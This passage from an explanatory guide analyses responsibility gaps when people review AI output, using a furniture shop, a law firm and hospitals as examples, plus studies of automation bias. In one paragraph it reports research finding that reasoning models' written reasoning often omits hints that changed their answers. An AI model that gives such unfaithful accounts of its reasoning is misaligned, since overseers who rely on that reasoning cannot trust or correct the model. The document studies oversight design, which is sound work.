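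*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a similar rule for chains of people and AI agents. Under this rule, whoever accepts a task is accountable for all of it, including any part they subcontract. The paper also recommends stricter controls on steps that cannot be undone, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. If the manager lets the assistant send replies as well as draft them, the shop loses its last chance to catch an error, and the advisers are no longer responsible for checking the replies.

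### The furniture shop's table

An analyst who interviewed the furniture shop's staff might produce this table.

| Responsibility | Who does it | Who answers for it | Evidence | Problem found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to each email | Assistant | Team lead | Saved draft, model version and policy text used | Responsibility without authority: the IT department writes the assistant's instructions |
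| Check each draft against the order and the refund policy | Adviser | Adviser | Log of edits and pages opened | Overloaded |
| Keep the policy text that the assistant reads up to date | Policy manager and web editor, in separate copies | Policy manager | Dated versions | Duplicated |
| Approve any offer above £100 | Team lead | Team lead | Signed approvals | Fragile: no deputy |
| Correct a wrong reply after it has gone out | Nobody | Nobody | None | Unassigned |
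| Review 50 sent replies a week for repeated errors | Senior adviser | Team lead | Weekly report | Uncommunicated: it is in the launch plan, which the senior adviser never saw |

Some of these problems are easy to fix. The team lead can appoint a deputy and tell the senior adviser about the weekly review. The policy manager and the web editor can agree on a single copy of the policy.

The overload is a harder problem, and it resembles the paralegal's in the law firm. Suppose each adviser receives 120 drafts in an eight-hour shift. That leaves four minutes for each draft, but a proper check takes six. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which discusses AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, describes a person in this position as "formally responsible but practically powerless". The shop could hire more advisers or allow a quicker check for simple questions about delivery dates. Until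 it does, whoever set the target is to blame for missed errors.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, adapted responsibility modelling to AI and applied it to a tool they were developing for people with type 2 diabetes. The tool predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. For each task, the researchers asked what would happen if someone did it badly, late or not at all. Many of their remedies required the clinician to discuss the prediction with the patient, study the tool's explanation and rely on clinical expertise. Each remedy was reasonable, but together they could lengthen consultations and leave the clinician bearing more of the risk. Ryan and colleagues worried that the clinician would become a "liability sink", an idea close to Elish's moral crumple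 zone.

The shop could easily do the same by also asking the advisers to correct wrong replies. The analyst should therefore recheck the table after each round of repairs, especially for overload.

### What the list leaves to judgement

Different analysts may produce very different lists. Simpson asked seven people, mostly drawn from a university, to model a meeting scheduler from the same three-page description. The smallest model had seven elements and the largest more than fifty. Two participants never used the link that shows who holds a responsibility, and a third misunderstood how it differed from the link that shows who has to take part in the work. The difference between these links is close to the difference between answering for a task and doing it, so an analyst should explain the two columns before asking anyone to fill them in.

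People may also give incomplete answers. Sommerville warns that they forget duties outside their daily work, and that many organisations would rather conceal who is to blame for a failure. He leaves the analyst to decide how much detail to include.

The table's most important limit is that it cannot establish whether a duty is misassigned, because it shows who holds the duty but not whether that person can perform it. Porter and colleagues suggest that a duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the holder's abilities and support, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. Lock and colleagues add questions such as what information the holder needs, where it comes from and what happens if it is wrong or late. These prompts are useful, but someone still has to judge the answers.

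Sommerville expected that people might reveal a misassigned duty by saying they lacked the skill or time for it. The advisers can report their overload because they know they are rushed. They can also compare a draft with an order record, but they may know too little consumer law to notice when a draft misstates a customer's legal rights, and so would have no reason to say they can't do that check. The analyst has to test separately whether an adviser could detect such an error with the information on the screen.

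## Describing the AI component and the people, and pairing them

The furniture shop's table lists the assistant alongside the advisers in its column of task performers. The table has no place to record whether an adviser can redirect the assistant while it writes, or whether the screen shows which paragraph of the refund policy a draft relies on. Without such details, an analyst cannot judge how much the shop can reasonably expect of an adviser. Mao and colleagues collect them in the first three steps of their method. The analyst describes the AI component, then describes each person who works with it, and then pairs the component with each person. Each pair is a candidate gap, which means it may contain a responsibility gap but has not been tested yet.

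### Step 1: describing the component

Mao and colleagues call the description of the component a system pattern. They borrowed the word from software design, where a pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem, but a system pattern doesn't solve anything. It is an arrangement of software and human control that recurs from one product to another. They write it as a formula:

P = C × T × S

C is control frequency, or how often people can intervene in what the component does. T is transparency level, or how much of its reasoning and uncertainty people can see and interpret. S stands for any other factors that matter in the case, such as how sensitive the data are. The multiplication signs mean only that a pattern combines a value of C, a value of T and any extra factors the analyst has chosen.

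To settle the value of C, the analyst asks when people can act and whether it makes a difference:

- Can someone set parameters or give instructions before the model generates anything?
- Can someone steer it while it is generating?
- Can someone approve or reject the output afterwards?
- How much do these interventions change what the system does?

People can control a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time mostly before and after it generates each answer. When software works through many steps using tools, the analyst mainly looks at whether people can monitor the intermediate steps.

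For T, the analyst asks whether people can see the model's reasoning steps and where its evidence came from, and whether reviewers can understand the output. The analyst then rates C and T each as high or low, which gives four patterns.

| | High transparency | Low transparency |
|---|---|---|
| High control | Co-generation: a person and the model work together continuously, as with an adaptive writing assistant | Blind steering: a person intervenes often without seeing why the model responds as it does, as with an opaque recommendation tool that updates in real time |
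| Low control | Review and approve: the model produces something interpretable and a person validates it afterwards, as with a tool that compiles reports | Autonomous generation: the model works with little control or explanation, as with an automatic summariser |

The two hospital scenarios that Mao and colleagues wrote for their user study fit opposite corners of the table. In one, an example of co-generation, a physician enters a patient's data during a consultation. The assistant proposes treatments and displays its reasoning, its confidence and the relevant guidelines. The physician can change an assumption or ask for alternatives, and immediately sees how each change affects the expected outcome.

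In the other scenario, software reads the records of discharged patients, writes each one a summary with medication instructions, and sends it. Staff occasionally read a selection. A coordinator receives periodic reports on how many messages went out and what patients thought of them. This is autonomous generation, and a patient could receive the wrong dosage instructions before anyone at the hospital had read the message.

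### Step 2: describing the people

The formula for a human role has the same form:

R = A × I × H

A is authority, which the analyst finds by asking who may approve, escalate or override an output. It can be operational (using the system directly), supervisory, or audit. I is the mode of interaction, or what the person actually does with the system. H covers other factors in the person's situation, such as expertise, workload and regulatory obligations.

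Three levels of authority and four modes of interaction give twelve combinations. Mao and colleagues keep five as roles and explain why they set aside each of the other seven.

| | Active control | Approval or validation | Monitoring or auditing | Correction or maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Operator | Rare, because validation normally needs independent authority | Of limited value, because it duplicates operating | Maintainer |
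| Supervisory | Uncommon, because senior people rarely do hands-on work | Reviewer | Coordinator | Usually delegated |
| Audit | Incompatible with an auditor's independence | Conflicts with the audit mandate | Auditor | A governance task that links findings to policy |

An operator steers the model continuously, and a maintainer makes adjustments and corrections after it generates something. A reviewer approves or rejects outputs. A coordinator oversees the process and manages communication among the people in it. An auditor checks afterwards whether the work complied with the rules and whether the records show how it happened.

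Two of the reasons in the bottom row are matters of principle. An auditor who approved outputs would later have to audit their own approvals. Most of the other reasons are only that a combination is unusual, which is weak grounds for leaving it out of a search for gaps. For example, a freelance translator who prompts a model, edits the result and approves it for the client has operational authority and also validates the output, which puts her in a cell that Mao and colleagues set aside as rare. An analyst who classified her only as an operator would miss the most important fact about the arrangement, that nobody independent checks the translation. It is safer to treat the excluded cells as warnings and record anyone who falls into one.

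### Step 3: pairing them

Candidate gaps come from combining patterns with roles:

G = P × R

Four patterns and five roles give 20 possible pairs, and Mao and colleagues name a gap for each. They expect a system to have a single pattern, so an analyst usually ends up with one candidate gap for each role. The table lists all 20 gaps by name, with shortened descriptions.

| | Operator | Reviewer | Coordinator | Maintainer | Auditor |
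|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-generation | Procedural: unsure when to step in or hand over | Redundancy: checks overlap and nobody knows who answers for which | Coordination: no clear line between operating and supervising | Temporal: updates lag behind use | Trace: frequent revisions obscure where content came from |
| Blind steering | Epistemic: intervenes without understanding the model | Informational: approves opaque results with too little explanation | Delegation: sees too little to allocate responsibility | Visibility: corrects faults without knowing their cause | Traceability: logs are incomplete |
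| Review and approve | Normative: answers for outcomes without authority to influence the system | Credibility: relies on partial or unreliable evidence from the model | Escalation: unclear who must respond to a problem | Feedback: information returns too late for timely correction | Control: finds breaches but cannot intervene |
| Autonomous generation | Disempowerment: answers for a process they did not see | Accountability: approves results they have no authority to modify | Ownership: several people share responsibility and none accepts it | Reactive: acts only after harm, so prevention belongs to nobody | Moral: justification comes only after the consequences |

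The physician using the treatment assistant is an operator in co-generation, so the table suggests a procedural gap. Suppose she corrects a kidney reading and the assistant revises both the dose and the rest of the plan. She may assume that it has rechecked the new combination of drugs, while its designers assumed that she would. The combination then goes unchecked, even though the physician and the assistant both took part throughout.

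A reviewer's problem under blind steering is a lack of information. For example, a designer might adjust an image generator dozens of times until the picture looks right, then send it to a brand manager for approval. The manager has full authority to reject the picture, but he cannot see what the model drew on, so he has no good way to tell whether it closely copies a photographer's work.

An auditor in the review-and-approve pattern may have plenty of information but no power. For example, staff at an insurance company might approve letters that a model drafts, each with the relevant policy clause attached. The auditor finds that many of last month's letters omitted the customer's right to appeal. She can report the omission, but she cannot stop this month's letters.

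The hospital's automatic follow-up messages illustrate the reactive gap. A technician corrects the software after a wrong message has led a patient to take the wrong dose. The technician has done the job properly, because that job is to fix faults that others report, but nobody had the job of preventing the first wrong message.

### The contract assistant in three steps

Mao and colleagues rate the law firm's contract assistant low on control because it works through the clauses and proposes revisions without anyone steering it along the way. They rate it low on transparency because reviewers cannot fully interpret why it flags a risk or suggests a change. They also add one factor of their own under S, high sensitivity, since a misreading could have serious legal and financial consequences. The result is

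p = (low control, low transparency, {high sensitivity})

and the first two values make it a case of autonomous generation.

They find the human roles by elimination. Neither the paralegal nor the senior lawyer operates or trains the model, which rules out operational authority. The review takes place before the contract is final, which rules out audit authority. Both people therefore have supervisory authority. The paralegal, who approves or modifies individual suggestions, is a reviewer. The senior lawyer, who oversees the process and seldom handles individual suggestions, is a coordinator.

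Pairing the pattern with these roles produces two candidate gaps. The paralegal has an accountability gap because she has formal authority to decide but cannot trace the evidence for a suggestion or follow the reasoning behind it, and high sensitivity makes a mistake serious. The senior lawyer has an ownership gap because they see only indirectly how the assistant arrives at its suggestions. Several people then share responsibility for what the software does, and perhaps none of them accepts it.

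The three steps are quick to apply, and they have narrowed a general unease about the assistant to two suspicions about two people. But an analyst needs to know how reliable the names in the table are before using them.

### A gap in every cell

No combination of pattern and role leads to a cell marked "no gap", which is awkward when the firm tries to improve its system. Suppose the vendor adds source references and readable reasons to each suggestion, roughly as Mao and colleagues go on to require. Transparency rises to high, and the pattern changes from autonomous generation to review and approve. The paralegal's accountability gap is replaced by a credibility gap, and the senior lawyer's ownership gap by an escalation gap. If the vendor also lets the paralegal steer the assistant clause by clause, the pattern becomes co-generation, which gives her a redundancy gap and the lawyer a coordination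 gap.

However much the firm improved the assistant, it would find a gap each time. The table can therefore prompt an analyst to ask a question, but it can't establish that a system is sound, and a gap in it isn't evidence that a system is bad. Mao and colleagues call the entries potential gaps, so their method isn't mistaken here. The danger is that a project team will fill in the table, see a named gap for each person, and report the names as findings.

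Some of the 20 entries are also not responsibility gaps in the sense of outcomes that nobody can fairly answer for. The redundancy gap resembles Sommerville's duplicated responsibility, and the trace and traceability gaps concern poor records, which can hide who was responsible. These are worth repairing, but counting them as responsibility gaps would overstate how often people escape responsibility.

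Steps 2 and 3 of the method conflict over whether an auditor should have control. In step 2, Mao and colleagues rule out auditors who have active control because it would compromise their independence. In step 3, an auditor who lacks the means to intervene has a control gap. At the insurance company, giving the auditor power to stop letters would close this gap but compromise her independence. It would be better to ask whether anyone else has the power and the duty to act on what she reports.

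Operators raise a similar difficulty. By definition, an operator controls the model through continuous interaction, yet half of the operator's cells belong to patterns with little opportunity for control. Anyone in those cells would have a job description that the software does not allow them to carry out. This can happen, for example, when a company replaces a tool that staff steered with one that runs by itself but keeps their job titles the same. Finding this mismatch would be useful, though the mismatch itself is more informative than the name "disempowerment gap".

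The wording can mislead even in the worked example. According to the table, a reviewer with an accountability gap has no authority to modify the results, but Mao and colleagues say the paralegal does have that authority. Their discussion of her case gives a better account, in which she lacks the evidence and understanding to use her authority well. That is closer to the informational gap under blind steering. An analyst who copied the table's description might recommend giving the paralegal permission to edit clauses, which she already has and which did not help her notice the liability cap.

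### What a rating of low control leaves out

The contract assistant and the hospital's follow-up software belong to the same pattern, although a paralegal reviews the contract suggestions while most of the hospital's messages go straight to patients. The contract assistant offers no control during generation but a good deal afterwards. Mao and colleagues provide questions that would reveal this difference, but they give no rule for combining the answers into a single rating. Another analyst could reasonably emphasise the paralegal's power to reject a clause and rate control as high, which would move the assistant to the blind steering pattern.

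*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a finer scale, with five levels defined by the user's role. A collaborator can freely modify the software's work and take over at any point. The software involves an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. The paper leaves open how to keep approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. The paralegal could easily start giving such approvals by the hundredth clause, and a rating of high or low control would not change if she did.

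*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) instead builds its five levels from four kinds of authority: to perform a task, to divide it into smaller tasks, to start it, and to change how the people and the AI work together. The two example systems differ in their authority to start a task. The contract assistant starts work when somebody uploads a contract, whereas the hospital software starts by itself after every hospital stay. So when a particular patient receives an automatic message, nobody has decided that this patient should receive it.

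The metamodel also allows the same actor to have different levels of autonomy for different tasks and contexts. Mao and colleagues expect each system to have one pattern, which is harder to defend. If the furniture shop lets its assistant send routine delivery updates but only draft replies to complaints, one product has two patterns. The analyst should describe each use separately, because a single description would leave out one of the patterns, and might well leave out the riskier one.

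Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified control and transparency to keep the method manageable, and they plan to divide both into smaller parts. Each addition would enlarge the table, and five levels of control alone would increase it from 20 cells to 50. A single project doesn't need the complete table. It is enough to record, beside the high or low rating, what each person can do before, during and after generation.

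### Three things that transparency can mean

Suppose the vendor of the contract assistant offers to link each suggestion to a statute or precedent, display the model's reasoning, or rewrite the suggestions so that a paralegal understands exactly what they would do. An analyst could use any of these improvements to justify changing transparency (T) from low to high. Mao and colleagues ask about all three aspects but combine them in one value, even though each affects a reviewer differently.

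The clearest evidence on sources comes from an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In it, 308 people answered difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, using replies from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The replies included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people ended up with the correct answer.

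| What the reply included | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped people both when the assistant was right and when it was wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the assistant in either case, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit when the assistant was wrong. A reviewer is there mainly to catch the assistant's errors (the right-hand column), so a firm that can add only one feature should probably choose sources.

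Even the best figure in that column is low, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which a firm cannot take for granted. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. A paralegal might do considerably better, because she knows more about contracts than these participants knew about their questions and has a professional reason to look things up, but the firm cannot assume she will follow a link just because it is there.

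Displayed reasoning also may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models hints that changed their answers, and their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Users of the leading commercial products may not see the original reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries of it, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

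Palod and colleagues also tested how a model's reasoning affects people who cannot check its answers themselves. They gave high school graduates problems from a demanding engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the correct ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75.0% of the correct answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, but these figures do not support that for wrong answers, which people accepted at nearly the same rate with or without the reasoning. The figures do suggest that the reasoning did not help people catch errors.

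Another group in the same experiment saw arguments for and against each answer, and accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers. Showing both sides is therefore promising for the design of a reviewer's screen. However, each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the improvement over seeing the answer alone is only about seven judgements out of 100.

Reviewers' opinions of which display is most helpful may be a poor measure of transparency. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), the 50 participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but their preferences did not match how well they verified the answers or how well their trust corresponded to the model's accuracy. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when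 the reasoning behind it contained errors. A paralegal may therefore find an explanation convincing only because the suggested clause already looks right to them.

The participants in *Critical or Compliant?* had the most difficulty noticing omissions. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains why omissions matter so much in legal work. If an AI draft cites a case that doesn't exist, a reviewer can find the error by looking up the citation, but if the draft leaves out a case that controls the outcome, the reviewer can discover it only by redoing the research. A New York judge described the neglect of controlling appellate decisions as a major problem with AI-generated court filings.

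The contract assistant can make both kinds of error. It inserted a liability cap of one month's fees, and a link to the client's instructions beside that suggestion could have exposed the mistake. It could also have failed to flag a dangerous clause already in the contract. There would then be no suggestion to attach a source to, and the paralegal would have to read the original contract as though the assistant had never looked at it. The firm could therefore truthfully rate the assistant's transparency as high even though its output would not show the reviewer this second kind of error.

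### Recording a candidate gap so that someone can test it

The extra factors, S and H, have little influence on the result as the method stands. Mao and colleagues add "under high contractual sensitivity" to the names of both gaps in the law firm, but the 20 cells depend only on control, transparency, authority and interaction. An assistant that drafted the firm's canteen menu, with the same controls and opacity, would lead to the same cells. Adding one factor with two values to each side would give 8 patterns, 10 roles and 80 cells, which is too many for most people to use.

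An analyst can use S to decide which candidates to test first, so that the contract assistant comes before the canteen menu. H deserves more attention than it gets in the worked example, where Mao and colleagues leave it empty for both people. The paralegal's workload and her knowledge of the relevant law belong there, because either could determine whether her check is realistic.

It is better to record a suspected gap in a sentence that describes what the person must do, what they can see and change, and what might prevent them from succeeding than to record only the gap's name, since the same name can cover quite different arrangements. For the paralegal, the analyst could write, "The paralegal must reject any revision that conflicts with the client's instructions, but the screen shows neither those instructions nor the source of the revision, and she has 200 clauses to check in a day."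 For the senior lawyer, the analyst could write, "The senior lawyer must confirm that the contract meets professional standards, but learns of a doubtful clause only if the paralegal reports it."

Any part of these sentences could be wrong. The paralegal may keep the client's instructions open in another window, and the senior lawyer may read every liability clause out of habit. The analyst can check by watching them work on a real contract.

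## Testing whether the person named can do what is asked

An analyst who watches the paralegal work can confirm what her screen shows and how many clauses she has to check, but must still judge whether anyone could do her job under those conditions. Mao and colleagues hold that at least one person must keep both decisive control over a system's outcomes and an informed understanding of them, but their method includes no test of whether the person named has either.

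Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, would assign a goal to an actor only if the goal is realizable, meaning that the actor can meet it with what the actor can observe and control, without doing more than the goal requires. If the duty in a candidate gap fails this test, the analyst has found that the organisation depends on a check the person named cannot perform. Sommerville would call such a duty misassigned or overloaded.

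### What makes a goal realizable

The rule applies to software, sensors and people alike. For each actor, the analyst lists what it can observe and what it controls. A goal permits some courses of events and rules out others. It is realizable if the actor could follow some procedure, using only the items on those two lists, that produces exactly the courses of events the goal permits:

RUN(actor) = HIST(goal)

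RUN stands for everything that can happen when the actor follows the procedure, and HIST for everything the goal permits.

The word "exactly" rules out meeting a goal by doing more than it requires. Letier and van Lamsweerde describe a controller that must switch on a mine's pump when the water is high but cannot observe the water level. It could guarantee the result by running the pump all the time, but they do not accept this solution because the goal does not require the pump to run when the mine is dry. The paralegal could similarly keep every unsound AI revision from reaching a client by rejecting all 200 suggestions, but then the firm would have no use for the assistant. When a manager points out that the reviewer can always say no, that may be the reviewer's only control.

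Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealizable if and only if at least one of five conditions holds. Most of their examples come from software for dispatching ambulances.

| Why the actor cannot meet the goal | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot observe something the goal depends on | The software cannot see where an ambulance really is | Supply the information, and make someone responsible for its accuracy |
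| It cannot control something the goal is meant to change | The software cannot make a crew drive to the incident | Split the goal: the software issues an order and the crew carries it out |
| The goal depends on the future | A level-crossing gate must be open if no train is going to arrive in the next few minutes | Use something the actor can know in time, or ask for less |
| Outside conditions can make the goal impossible | No ambulance is free near the incident | Prevent the condition, for example by always keeping an ambulance free in each sector, or write an exception |
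| The actor can postpone the goal for ever | A crew must set out "eventually" | Set a deadline |

Letier and van Lamsweerde's aircraft example shows how an analyst splits an impossible goal. A plane should have reverse thrust, which uses the engines to slow it down, as soon as it is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot observe this movement, so they first replace "moving on the runway" with "wheels turning". The autopilot cannot observe the wheels directly either, so they add a sensor that sends a pulse while the wheels turn.

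| Statement | Who can meet it |
|---|---|
| If the plane is moving on the runway, enable reverse thrust | Not the autopilot, which cannot observe the movement |
| The wheels turn when the plane is moving on the runway, and only then | Nobody, because this is an assumption about the world |
| The pulse is on when the wheels are turning, and only then | The wheel sensor |
| If the pulse is on, enable reverse thrust | The autopilot |

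The last three statements together guarantee the first, and each of the two devices has a goal it can meet. But Letier and van Lamsweerde point out that the assumption is too strong. On a wet runway a plane can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without its wheels turning. The sensor and the autopilot would then both work perfectly, but the plane would have no reverse thrust. Splitting a goal in this way often replaces something the actor cannot observe with something it can, so the analyst has to ask when one might occur without the other.

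### Five reasons the paralegal cannot do it

Suppose the law firm tells the paralegal to ensure that every AI revision is legally sound. The instruction fails for all five reasons.

The paralegal can observe a revision's wording but not whether it is legally sound. The repair resembles the wheel sensor. The assistant shows the client's instruction and the legal source behind each revision, and the paralegal compares the revision with them. Someone else, perhaps the lawyer who maintains the firm's templates, takes responsibility for the accuracy of the links. This split also assumes that a revision is sound if it agrees with its source and its instruction. That assumption can fail, because two revisions might each pass the check and still contradict each other.

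She does not control what the assistant writes or what happens to the contract after it leaves her. The other side's lawyers could reinstate the cap during negotiations despite her check. She controls which revisions go into the draft she passes on, so her duty should be limited to that draft. Letier and van Lamsweerde divide responsibility similarly for a hospital monitor. The software cannot make a nurse attend a patient whose pulse is dangerous, so they give the software the goal of raising an alarm and the nurse the goal of responding to it. The analyst then has to ask whether the nurse can respond to every alarm.

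Whether she can carry out the instruction also depends on the future, because a court may decide next year that a standard clause is unenforceable. The firm can ask only that a revision be sound under the law on the day she reviews it.

Conditions outside her control can make the duty impossible. The client may have given no instructions about liability, or the contract may fall under foreign law that nobody at the firm knows. Her workload is another such condition, since she does not choose how many clauses arrive and cannot check 200 properly in a day. The firm could limit how many contracts she receives, or write an exception that lets her pass unresolved clauses to the senior lawyer. The exception would give the senior lawyer more work, and the analyst would have to test whether the senior lawyer can do it too.

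Finally, the instruction gives her no deadline, so a doubtful revision could stay in her queue for months without her breaking the rule. Adding a deadline solves this, but a tight one makes her workload worse.

The firm can fix three of these faults by rewording the duty. The missing evidence and the workload are more serious because the firm would have to change the software or the staffing to fix them.

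A duty that passes all five questions may still be one that people often fail to carry out. In the formal model, an actor either observes something or does not, but a person can have the right source on the screen and still overlook the conflict, especially late in the day. So the analyst also needs to know how often reviewers catch the errors they are able to catch.

### When the AI's advice is wrong

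Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a correct one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

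Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could use ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources throughout, and were free to ignore the recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Without knowing which group each physician was in, three doctors scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

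The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages probably understate the damage in the flawed cases, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the second group may never have seen the errors.

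Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A misleading letter from a specialist might have lowered the scores just as much, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial's design supports their objection. No group received the same errors from a human and no group worked without advice, so the trial cannot show that physicians trust a machine more than they trust a colleague.

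The objection matters less to an analyst, who needs to know whether errors get past the reviewer, whatever the psychological reason. The reason does affect the remedy, however. A warning might help if the problem were special trust in machines, but people who are simply misled by false information need something true to compare it with.

Even having the information needed to catch an AI's error may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI classified patients wrongly and physicians had the information to see this. In the first, a treatment worked equally well for two groups of patients, and in the second it worked for neither. The physicians relied on the AI's classification both times, and in the second experiment they did not notice that the treatment was useless.

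Experience only partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The software was fictitious and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these percentages do not predict what happens in a clinic, but they weaken the argument that reviewers will catch errors because they are experts.

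The physicians in Pakistan also had more time than many reviewers. They had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes per case, while the paralegal has 2.4 minutes per clause in an eight-hour day. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists time pressure, financial incentives that favour speed, and fatigue among the conditions that can worsen automation bias.

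### Warning the reviewer

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three cases for everyone. Half the physicians also received two kinds of warning. The first, an accuracy anchor, told them how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. The second, a confidence signal, showed a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

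The physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anywhere from slight to substantial. The same physicians received both warnings, so it is unclear from the trial which one helped. The confidence signal seems the more likely cause, because a physician cannot tell from an overall accuracy figure which case to doubt.

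In Letier and van Lamsweerde's terms, the signal gives the reviewer something new to observe, but it also brings a new assumption, that the light turns red when the advice is wrong. The trial may have been a favourable test of that assumption because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so three other models had a good chance of disagreeing with those errors. Other models may share a mistake that a model makes by itself, and the light would then stay green. A firm that adopts such a signal should measure how often it misses real errors, and make someone responsible for it.

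### Where review helps

Human review can also work well. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

A small trial at Kyoto University Hospital found a benefit from using text written by a language model. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 physicians write discharge summaries and referral letters for six fictional eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Eye specialists rated each document's overall quality from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

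| | Discharge summaries | Referral letters |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft that nobody reviewed | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Physician writing alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| AI draft that a physician reviewed and edited | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Physicians' review improved the drafts considerably. The reviewed drafts were also better than what physicians wrote without help, although for summaries this difference could be due to chance. Only one specialist rated each document, and the model was a small one the hospital chose for speed. The ratings measure overall quality, so they do not show what proportion of the errors the physicians found.

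In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul edited AI drafts of discharge notes for the same 50 cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed this false statement, but the least experienced left it in. Yet raters scored the unedited drafts about a tenth of a point higher on a five-point scale than the edited ones for completeness and correctness. That difference disappeared in a check that counted only the first time each rater saw a case. Editing made the notes more concise but may also have removed some useful details.

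The results for messages to patients are less encouraging. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors handled patients' messages using AI-drafted replies, some of which contained planted errors, and on average missed more of the errors than they corrected. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. It also describes a study in which retina specialists working with GPT-4 produced better answers overall than either the specialists or the AI systems alone.

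The results are probably mixed because some errors are much easier to check than others. The physicians in Seoul could look in the patient's record for a splint, but those in Pakistan had to decide whether a diagnosis was right, and no document in front of them contained the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) likewise reports, from other research, that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, the corrections often concerned names, doses and details of tests, which a clinician can compare with the record or memory.

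Omissions are harder to catch because the note has no text for the reviewer to check. O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions account for most errors in AI-written notes. Material was missing for 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented. In Seoul, the notes that physicians wrote without the AI often had the same omissions as its drafts, which suggests that many of the missing details were unimportant. It also suggests that reviewers may not notice when a draft lacks details they would not have thought to include.

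For each reviewer, then, the analyst should ask what they compare the output with, and which kinds of error that comparison cannot reveal.

Checking also takes time that the organisation may have hoped to save. O'Kane and colleagues report that editing one draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, also warns of lost time in its title.

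### Trying it with planted errors

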